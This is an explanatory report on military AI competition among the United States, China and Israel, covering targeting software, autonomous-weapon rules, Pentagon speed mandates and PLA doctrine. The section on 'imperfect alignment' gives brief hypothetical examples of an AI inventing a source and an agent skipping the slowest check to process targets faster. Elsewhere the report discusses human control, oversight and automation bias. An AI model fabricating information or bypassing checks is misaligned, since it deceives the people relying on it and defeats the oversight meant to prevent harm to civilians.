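# Military AI competition among the United States, China and Israel: doctrine, speed of adoption and the effect on safety

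## What is military AI, and who is competing with whom?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, and much of it does not involve weapons. In *Artificial intelligence in military domain*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, includes logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. The sharpest arguments are about software that helps officers plan and command operations and choose what to strike. The United States, China and Israel are all building such software into their forces, and strategists in each country warn that a slow military will lose an advantage to a faster one.

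The US Department of Defense, usually called the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War in its own documents since September 2025, though its legal name is unchanged. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) are far smaller than either and have fought on several fronts since October 2023.

### Decision aids, weapons and language models

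A decision-support system sorts information or recommends an action to a person, who then decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes one use. The software holds data on the daily habits of people an army already suspects, searches for other people with similar data, and lists them as possible targets. Someone still has to work out whether a person on the list is a fighter or only has similar habits.

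An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone might fly to a set area, compare its camera images with a stored profile of a tank, and dive on whatever matches. People decide in advance to attack tanks in that area for the next hour, and the machine selects the specific tank. Autonomous weapons don't strictly need AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines. AI may allow such weapons to work in cluttered, changing surroundings and to pick out individual people.

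An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the risk depends heavily on whether that person has the time, information and authority to disagree.

General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, are newer. They can summarise reports, answer questions about them and draft plans. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, reportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition for destroying a given target. The Intercept reported in 2024 that the chatbot's advertised advice on airstrikes was "worthless". A model used this way is also a decision aid, but commercial companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models, for the public and for business,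 and armed forces adapt them afterwards. Because these models were not designed for one military task with a known set of inputs, it is harder to say what testing would be sufficient.

### From finding a target to striking it

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the series of steps between noticing a possible target and judging the result of an attack, and militaries can use software at every step. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, divides it into six steps. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, applies the same sequence to "dynamic" targets, those that turn up too late for the planned list.

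| Step | What has to happen | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target in images, signals or reports | Scan more data than analysts could read and flag likely matches |
| Fix | Establish its exact position and confirm what it is | Combine readings from several sensors |
| Track | Follow it as it moves | Update its location, or send an alert when a particular phone reaches a particular place |
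| Target | Choose a weapon, estimate harm to civilians, check the law, obtain approval | Rank targets, list available weapons, estimate collateral damage |
| Engage | Attack | Guide the weapon and, if the weapon is autonomous, select the target as well |
| Assess | Judge what the attack did | Compare images from before and after |

In real operations, the six steps overlap, and a failed check at one stage sends people back to an earlier one. Setting a campaign's goals is slower work that happens at a level above these steps, and Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for it is still mostly an aspiration. Armies also divide the cycle differently. According to *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army brigades and divisions still use a four-part version: decide, detect, deliver, assess.

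*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike that predates the present wave of AI. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Reporting, checking and deciding took up around four-fifths of that hour, and these are the steps that decision-support software is meant to shorten. But the strike did not kill Saddam, whom American soldiers captured that December. A faster process would have delivered the bomb sooner without making the original report any more reliable.

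Militaries have recently used decision-support AI mostly in this early part of the cycle. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) places it in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks, before force is used. Legal scholars have been slower to address it. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most of the debate has been about autonomous weapons, with comparatively little about the software that helps people choose targets.

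### Approving, supervising, or absent

How much control a person keeps is separate from how capable the software is. Discussions of human control usually start from the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

When a person approves each action, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "semi-autonomous". The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category, such as a model of tank. The machine may find, track and rank possible targets, and even time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target.

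When a person supervises, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervision helps only if the operator can see what is happening and has time to react. When no person supervises, nobody can intervene after activation. This may be by design or because the weapon has flown out of radio range. Soldiers and diplomats often describe these arrangements as having a human in, on or out of "the loop".

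The American Patriot air-defence missile system has two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that how a system is classified depends as much on its settings, orders and rules of engagement as on its hardware.

Washington is debating whether the rules for weapons should cover targeting software. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that any software able to select and engage targets unaided should count as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside one drone or commands a thousand. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space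 Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a lighter revision.

The main worry is that a person can approve every strike and still decide very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, can lead an officer to approve strikes passively. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warns of the "de facto" automation of life-and-death decisions and calls for keeping the speed and scale of these systems within users' cognitive capacities. The ICRC said in a submission to the United Nations that the humans using a system must still comply with the law, and that the system cannot do it for them.

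### A rivalry, an alliance and a regional war

The United States and China are rivals, and no other state matches their size in AI. They remain divided over how to control its military use, including in nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report from Beijing (Chu, 2026, *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*). Their militaries have not fought each other with these systems, so each relies on its expectations of what the other might do. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, in which a recurring fear is that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles before China can use them. China has about 620 nuclear warheads in total, while the United States keeps some 1,800 deployed. China's deterrent depends on enough of its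 warheads surviving a first strike.

Israel is an ally of the United States rather than a rival. The two fought Iran in the same war in 2026, and they exchange technology and ideas. In *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, Hadas Lorber of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) urges Israel to imitate the American approach of building AI into the whole chain of command, and to pursue joint research and "integration between operational AI systems". Lorber leads a project to strengthen Israeli-American relations, so this is advocacy as well as analysis. Another INSS paper, from February 2026, describes Israel as increasingly reliant on digital infrastructure under foreign control, including global cloud providers and semiconductor supply chains.

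Israel competes mainly with nearby enemies and hardly at all with China. Those enemies are Iran; Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports; and Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza and led the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel. None of them has an AI industry on the American or Chinese scale. Israel is under pressure to move quickly because it has to find mobile launchers and hidden commanders during the fighting, and much less because Hezbollah might field better AI.

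Israel belongs in an account of American and Chinese competition because it has used these tools in combat, at scale, while the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, suggests that European forces learn from both Israel and the United States. Israel "banks" thousands of targets before a conflict and uses AI-enabled databases to keep them current. The United States has the Maven Smart System, a platform for combining sensor data and managing targets, which every US combatant command already uses, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Gaza may be a poor guide to a war in the western Pacific, however, because Israel has controlled the air over Gaza and gathered data on its population for years, while two large powers would be jamming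 and deceiving each other's sensors from the first hour.

### Three contests called a "race"

The ICRC states that an arms race is underway in new military technologies, including AI. The term "arms race" covers at least three contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

One part of the competition is the race to build better AI models and get the chips they run on. The United States is ahead in advanced chips, and Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told the Times that this lead adds to Chinese anxiety.

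Another is the race to adopt AI, which means getting trained units to use the technology in real work as well as buying it. Ukraine has no frontier AI company, but it runs its drone war through Delta, a system that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers. Bondar and Mande hold Delta up as an example for the United States, where each service is building its own version. U.S. Army units told them that they were struggling with tactical software that didn't fit their needs.

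The last is the race to act faster in battle by completing the targeting cycle before the enemy does. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That is a projection about an adversary, and nobody has measured it, but it can still shape what Chinese planners ask for. Scholars of international politics call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

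### What anyone can know

Official documents are good evidence of what a military tells its people to do. Directive 3000.09 defines "semi-autonomous" for the Pentagon and specifies which officials must approve which weapons, but it doesn't show how carefully officers read target files. The United States publishes far more such documents than China does.

Budgets and procurement records reveal priorities and are hard to fake over time. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 sought roughly $54 billion for it. Such an increase is strong evidence of intent but weak evidence of capability, because Congress may not appropriate the full amount and troops must still be trained to use the drones it buys.

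Leaks and testimony can reveal more about how militaries use AI in practice, but they are hard to check. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants, comes from reporting by the magazine +972. Insiders can describe what happened on their own shift, but they may not know how typical it was. Public documents sometimes support part of a leak. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 with a larger role for AI. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) separately mentions updates to the joint targeting manual, including 50 revised definitions. This supports the claim that the doctrine was revised, but not that the revision gives AI a larger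 role.

Claims from the battlefield need the most care. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran in about a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. The head of US Central Command called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The strike count may well be right, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed, since aircraft, munitions and months of earlier planning also set the pace. The claim that AI was useful also comes from the command that chose to rely on it.

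Outsiders studying China's military AI rely heavily on military journals and academic papers. These are informative about what Chinese officers fear and hope for, but they are a poor guide to what units have, and a researcher who wants funding has reason to stress the American threat. China has shown self-flying drones and "robot dogs" at parades and exhibitions, but experts told Euronews, in *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026), that outsiders still cannot tell the extent of its military AI.

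## What does American doctrine now require?

American policy on military AI comes mainly from orders by the president and the defence secretary, which rank above the manuals that tell units how to fight. The central document is a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. It orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets deadlines, several of only 30 days. Directive 3000.09, an older and more cautious rule, still governs autonomous weapons, but President Trump has since told the Pentagon to revise it.

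### The AI-first order

Hegseth uses "AI-first" to mean that each part of the department should imagine how it would have designed its procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild them that way. Suppose a headquarters writes its plans over several weeks, passing a draft from office to office. Giving every office a chatbot would only speed up the old process. An AI-first headquarters might instead have software draft several complete plans in an afternoon and have its officers look for flaws.

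Under the order, budget officials will review any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI or autonomy, and may adjust its funding. Service chiefs, and the combatant commanders who direct American forces in a region or specialised field, had 30 days to appoint someone to lead the work.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show everyone else how fast the department can move. Two of them focus on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

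| Project | Area | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Builds better simulations and links them to development and operations |
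| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turns technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replaces "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo does not explain |
| GenAI.mil | Administration and general use | Gives leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration and general use | Works out a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

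Agent Network comes closest to the choice of targets. Its one-line description mentions "kill chain execution", which could mean that an agent prepares a strike for an officer to approve, or that it carries one out. Directive 3000.09 would normally apply only in the second case.

Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. A military user had to demonstrate a first version within six months, by early July. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

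### New models in 30 days

Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that the department can't rely on ones that are "months or years old". He tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to arrange with AI companies to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline becomes a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that can't do it will struggle to win contracts, however good its model is.

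The rule requires the Pentagon to be able to switch to a new model within 30 days, but it does not require every unit to switch. This is still demanding, because in that month engineers have to connect the model to military networks, security staff have to authorise it, and testers have to find out where it fails. The memo sets no minimum for the testing. A new model may well be more reliable than the one it replaces, but it will probably fail in different situations, so a unit that has spent weeks learning the old model's weaknesses has to start again.

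### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

The memo requires officials to eliminate "blockers" where they slow experiments and fielding. These include limits on data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring rules, and "test and evaluation and certification". Hegseth tells staff to weigh the risks "as if we were at war".

The under secretary for research and engineering has set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". In practice these are the Pentagon's own rules, set out in its directives, instructions and service regulations. The board could, for example, drop a regulation that requires a second round of security paperwork before a model can run on a base's network. It cannot waive a test required by an act of Congress, though it can take the problem to more senior officials. The board can therefore remove safeguards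 that exist only as Pentagon policy.

### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models, and it can forbid uses that the law allows. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that sold its model on these terms could not, for example, use the contract to keep the model out of autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them as a class.

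The Pentagon would still have to obey the law of war, the Constitution and its own directives. But the term removes one outside check and leaves government lawyers to decide what "lawful" means for technology that few laws mention. The same passage bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. It also makes "objectivity" another leading purchasing criterion and gives the AI office 90 days to work out how to measure it.

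### Measuring speed every month

The AI office must also create metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time", which will be a focus of the projects' monthly reports. Other metrics will cover how much people use each system and how it affects missions. These usage and impact figures will be the main basis for deciding which systems to fund and which to drop.

Project managers will understand from this that a slow or little-used system may lose its budget. The unclassified text does not require a monthly count of errors, such as false identifications or strikes that someone halted at the last moment. The office could include errors when it defines "mission impact", and the memo's classified annex may require more.

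### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

In the memo's best-known judgment, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers or users intend. A model that invents a source when it can't find one is imperfectly aligned, and so is an agent that skips the slowest check when told to process targets faster. If Hegseth uses the word this way, he is accepting that the armed forces will field some systems that occasionally do things their commanders did not want.

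Managers also use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices, and Hegseth does so elsewhere in the memo. He describes his order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and wants existing AI guidance brought into line with it. The sentences around the one on alignment are about learning speed and adoption rates. Hegseth may therefore only be telling staff not to wait until every office agrees, which is ordinary advice in a large bureaucracy. The technical sense seems more likely in a document about AI models, but the text is ambiguous, and an official could cite the sentence to support either reading.

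Even on the technical reading, the memo omits most of what someone would need to apply its judgment that one risk outweighs another. Hegseth estimates neither risk. He also doesn't say how much misalignment is too much, who decides, or whether the answer depends on the system. He is very likely right about a tool that drafts supply requests, since a clerk can correct a bad draft and delay wastes everyone's time. But the memo applies the same judgment to software that nominates people as targets, where it is much harder to defend.

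### The principles it inherited

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. Staff were to remain responsible for what AI systems do and take deliberate steps against unintended bias. Systems were to be traceable, so that the relevant people understood how they worked and where their data came from. They were also to be reliable, with "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses throughout each system's life, and governable, so that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

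The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the Pentagon set six priorities for "Responsible AI" in 2021 and issued the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* a year later. The *Pathway* broke the priorities into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices.

The pathway also argued for speed, on the grounds that soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust and that careful testing speeds adoption by earning their trust. Hegseth also wants faster adoption, but he blames the delay on procedure and counts test and evaluation among the possible obstacles. Both diagnoses could be right for different systems. For example, a logistics tool may sit idle for a year awaiting a security authorisation, while pilots may refuse to fly beside a drone that nobody has properly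 tested.

Hegseth did not repeal the five principles, and his memo never mentions them, but it redefines "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". GAO takes the memo to mean that Responsible AI now involves using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That definition has little to do with traceability or the ability to shut a system down. The reliability principle is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because it calls for "well-defined uses" and these models have no short list of them.

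### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 has set the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, and the current text dates from January 2023. When the Pentagon issued that version, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements for developing autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular one. The directive does not ban "killer robots" or require a human to approve every attack, although people often describe it in these ways.

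The directive's basic standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". For a missile that seeks radars in a set area, it might be enough for an officer to choose the area and time and to know how the missile behaves.

The US Department of Defense requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Operators need training, a display they can understand, and clear ways to turn functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon. If its software changes after initial operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

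Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials decide again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can restart the process.

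The exemptions from this senior review are broad:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels in a similar way;
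- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon. It therefore usually does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, however much the officer relies on the recommendation.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which is a weaker standard than the lowest possible risk. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review entirely in an "urgent military need". So the Pentagon had already accepted a trade-off between safety and military advantage before 2026, but it named the people who had to make that trade-off for each weapon and listed what they had to verify first.

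Read literally, Hegseth's January memo could let the Barrier Removal Board waive parts of the directive, because the directive is Pentagon policy and not an act of Congress. But the directive's own waiver procedure gives that power only to the deputy secretary. The memo does not mention the directive, so it is unclear which procedure would prevail. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the board, is also one of the officials who must approve a weapon before development.

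Congress could remove the doubt by putting the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules. If those rules became law, the board could not waive them.

### Trump's June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

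NSPM-11 repeats much of Hegseth's programme. Agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff "without delay", and must buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

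On safety, however, Trump's memorandum is more careful than Hegseth's January memo. It requires "rigorous" testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for it. It also defines some terms that the January memo lacked. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. An agent that often misreads its instructions is hard to steer, but it is still controllable if an operator sees each mistake in time and can stop it. Accepting imperfect alignment is far less dangerous when control is good, and Hegseth's sentence would have been easier to apply if he had stated that condition.

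Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by about September 3), followed by annual reviews. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also warned of "friendly fire and civilian harm" if a revision significantly weakened the safeguards (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

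In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known version and, as far as outsiders can tell, is still in force. But the Pentagon could have changed its practice without publishing anything, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex.

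### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that the United States already leads in computing power, AI models and the capital to pay for both, and that its forces hold two decades of combat data that "no other military can replicate". But soldiers benefit only when these advantages reach their units. If approval takes two years, American troops will fight with software that the public stopped using long ago. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has therefore told the department to match the pace of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*.

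On this view, caution also causes deaths, because the White House expects AI to protect American troops and make strikes more precise, with less harm to civilians. If that is right, people die during every month of unnecessary review, and no inquiry will identify them. According to the June memorandum, competitors are fielding their own systems with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", so American delay would not keep such weapons off the battlefield.

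Hegseth also argues that speed makes systems better, because soldiers use tools in ways nobody planned for and developers learn more from a week with them than from a year of meetings. Small teams should give operators a system, gather complaints within days and send out a corrected version before the enemy has adapted to the old one. A department that waits for a finished product finds its mistakes late, perhaps in the first week of a major war. Some companies restrict how the military may use their models, but both memoranda assume that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide those uses, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them in the middle of a campaign.

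This is a serious case, and the argument about learning is probably its strongest part. Such learning works best where users notice mistakes quickly and can undo them. A staff officer will spot a wrong date in a draft order, but a unit that bombs the wrong house may never find out who was inside, so developers get no complaint to act on. The promised reduction in civilian deaths also depends on the systems' accuracy, which the Pentagon can learn only by testing them.

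### A renamed office and a planned command

Much of this work falls to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after Trump ordered all federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical breakthrough. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programmes would continue "uninterrupted".

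The office has become less transparent, though. Its website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail".

Hegseth announced a larger change on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The stated reason is again speed. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes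 the command as a response to a buying system that can't keep up with the technology.

Combatant commands normally direct forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to also have "service-like authorities", which would give it more say over what the military buys and whom it trains. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets out the schedule (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials were to send guidance to the forces by December 4, consult Congress on the new powers by December 31, and send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command is due to reach "initial operational capability", when it can do part of its job, by October 1, 2027.

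Congress has to pass a law to authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some version of the organisation could still start work. Unless the revision of Directive 3000.09 changes the rules first, the new command's commander will need the same senior approvals as any other commander to use an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories.

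## What does Chinese doctrine call for, and how much of it exists?

China has published no counterpart to Hegseth's memo or Directive 3000.09. Outsiders piece its doctrine together from speeches by Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the armed forces, from military journals, and from the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, China's high command. These texts are fairly clear about what China wants. Analysts use tenders, contracts and parades to judge how much of it exists. Such evidence can show that the PLA has requested or owns a system, but it rarely shows that troops use it well.

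### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanization gave it modern machines such as tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization links those machines through networks and shared data. Intelligentization adds AI, so that software can interpret the data and suggest or take action. The PLA calls the fighting that should result "intelligentized warfare", with AI used throughout sensing, command and weapons. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) find that the PLA is working on informatization and intelligentization at the same time.

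Suppose an enemy radar guards a stretch of coast. A mechanized force sends aircraft to bomb it. An informatized force has a satellite pass the radar's position to a ship, which fires a missile. In an intelligentized force, software would pick the radar out of thousands of signals, work out that several missile batteries depend on it, and propose hitting it first.

The last step matters most to Chinese planners, because they think of war as a contest between whole systems. On this view, an army is a system of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons that can collapse while most of its weapons are still intact. The PLA's approach, which it calls "system destruction warfare", aims to paralyse an opponent by striking the points on which everything else depends, such as communication networks and command posts. The Pentagon thinks this is probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of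 war". Under a companion concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI is meant to find the weak points. This is hard even for a large staff, because a modern military has a huge number of connections and their importance changes during the fighting.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, set out an ambitious proposal for military AI in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, in August 2026. According to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, Zhu wants the PLA to gather vast amounts of battlefield data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. In the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology made a more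 modest proposal, in which people and machines decide together and software helps commanders process information and draw up plans.

Zhu expects "cognitive" warfare to become the core of advanced combat power. The PLA uses the word for operations against an opponent's emotions, beliefs and reasoning. Such an operation might involve persuading the public in Taiwan that resistance is hopeless or giving a foreign commander false information. Zhu also argues that fairly small investments in new technology could bring China relatively large strategic gains. Both articles are proposals by military academics, and the PLA may adopt little of what they suggest.

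### What Xi ordered in July 2026

Xi's statements carry more authority than any journal's. On July 30, 2026, he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", develop its network information systems and "gradually build an intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) takes this English wording from the state news agency Xinhua.

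Xi's word "gradually" contrasts with Hegseth's 30-day deadlines. Xi set no date for the intelligent system, although he told the PLA to meet its wider goals for its 2027 centenary on schedule. He also made combat capability the standard for judging all modernisation and called for rigorous testing under realistic conditions, whereas Hegseth's memo counts testing among the possible obstacles to speed. This does not necessarily mean that Chinese systems get more testing than American ones, since a leader may demand realistic tests because he suspects that his forces have been faking them.

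Xi put politics before technology in the speech. According to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), he called political loyalty the foundation of the army and told the Party to make sure "the gun" always obeys it. He also demanded tighter supervision of major projects as part of his campaign against corruption.

### From a chain of command to a set of rules

*把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how combat systems become intelligent"), by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, is the most detailed recent account of how AI might change the PLA's organisation. The article, which appeared in the *PLA Daily* on November 12, 2026, and on China Military Online, describes a three-phase process.

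At first, the armed forces add AI without changing their organisation. A headquarters uses software to sort images or compare routes, while its officers collect data and learn how far to trust the results. Once AI is widely used, the old structure becomes an obstacle, and the PLA would have to reorganise around flatter commands and partly autonomous units. Eventually the combat system would sense, decide and adapt largely by itself.

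Sheng and co-authors think this requires a different kind of command. Orders now pass down the hierarchy one level at a time, which they consider too slow. They want commanders to do more of their work in advance by writing down rules of engagement, limits on delegated authority and instructions for working together. Many "micro decision centres" could then act at once. For example, a group of drones that lost contact with headquarters could go on choosing targets within its rules instead of waiting for new orders.

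Human control would loosen in stages, from approving each step to only supervising, and the paper accepts that people may eventually be "out of the loop". It also calls the human the designer of the rules and the final arbiter. These ideas are consistent only if the human decision comes before the fighting, when somebody writes the rules. American policy can allow something similar with radar-seeking missiles, and in both cases the rules have to anticipate what the machine will encounter.

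The paper warns that a system may misjudge a situation without anyone noticing, that investigators may struggle to find the cause, and that responsibility may be unclear afterwards. It calls for every system to pass stability tests before entering service and for human checks in the chain of decisions. It also recommends that a system hand the matter to a person when it has low confidence in its answer. That would help with doubtful cases, but AI systems can also be confident and wrong, and this rule would not catch those errors.

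They also point out that a tightly connected force can fail all at once. If an enemy corrupts the data behind one sensor, other machines may act on the false reading and spread the damage before anyone intervenes. To prevent this, they recommend distributing functions across many platforms and using monitoring software to isolate the faulty part. All of these recommendations come from a newspaper article, and no public evidence shows that the PLA enforces them.

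### Can AI stand in for commanders the Party doesn't trust?

Delegating decisions to thousands of small centres fits poorly with the PLA's first duty, which is to obey the Party. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who looks after the Party's interests. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of the PLA's weaknesses, argues that this arrangement could cause disagreement in combat and limit initiative. Chinese leaders regard it as a strength because it keeps the army under Party control.

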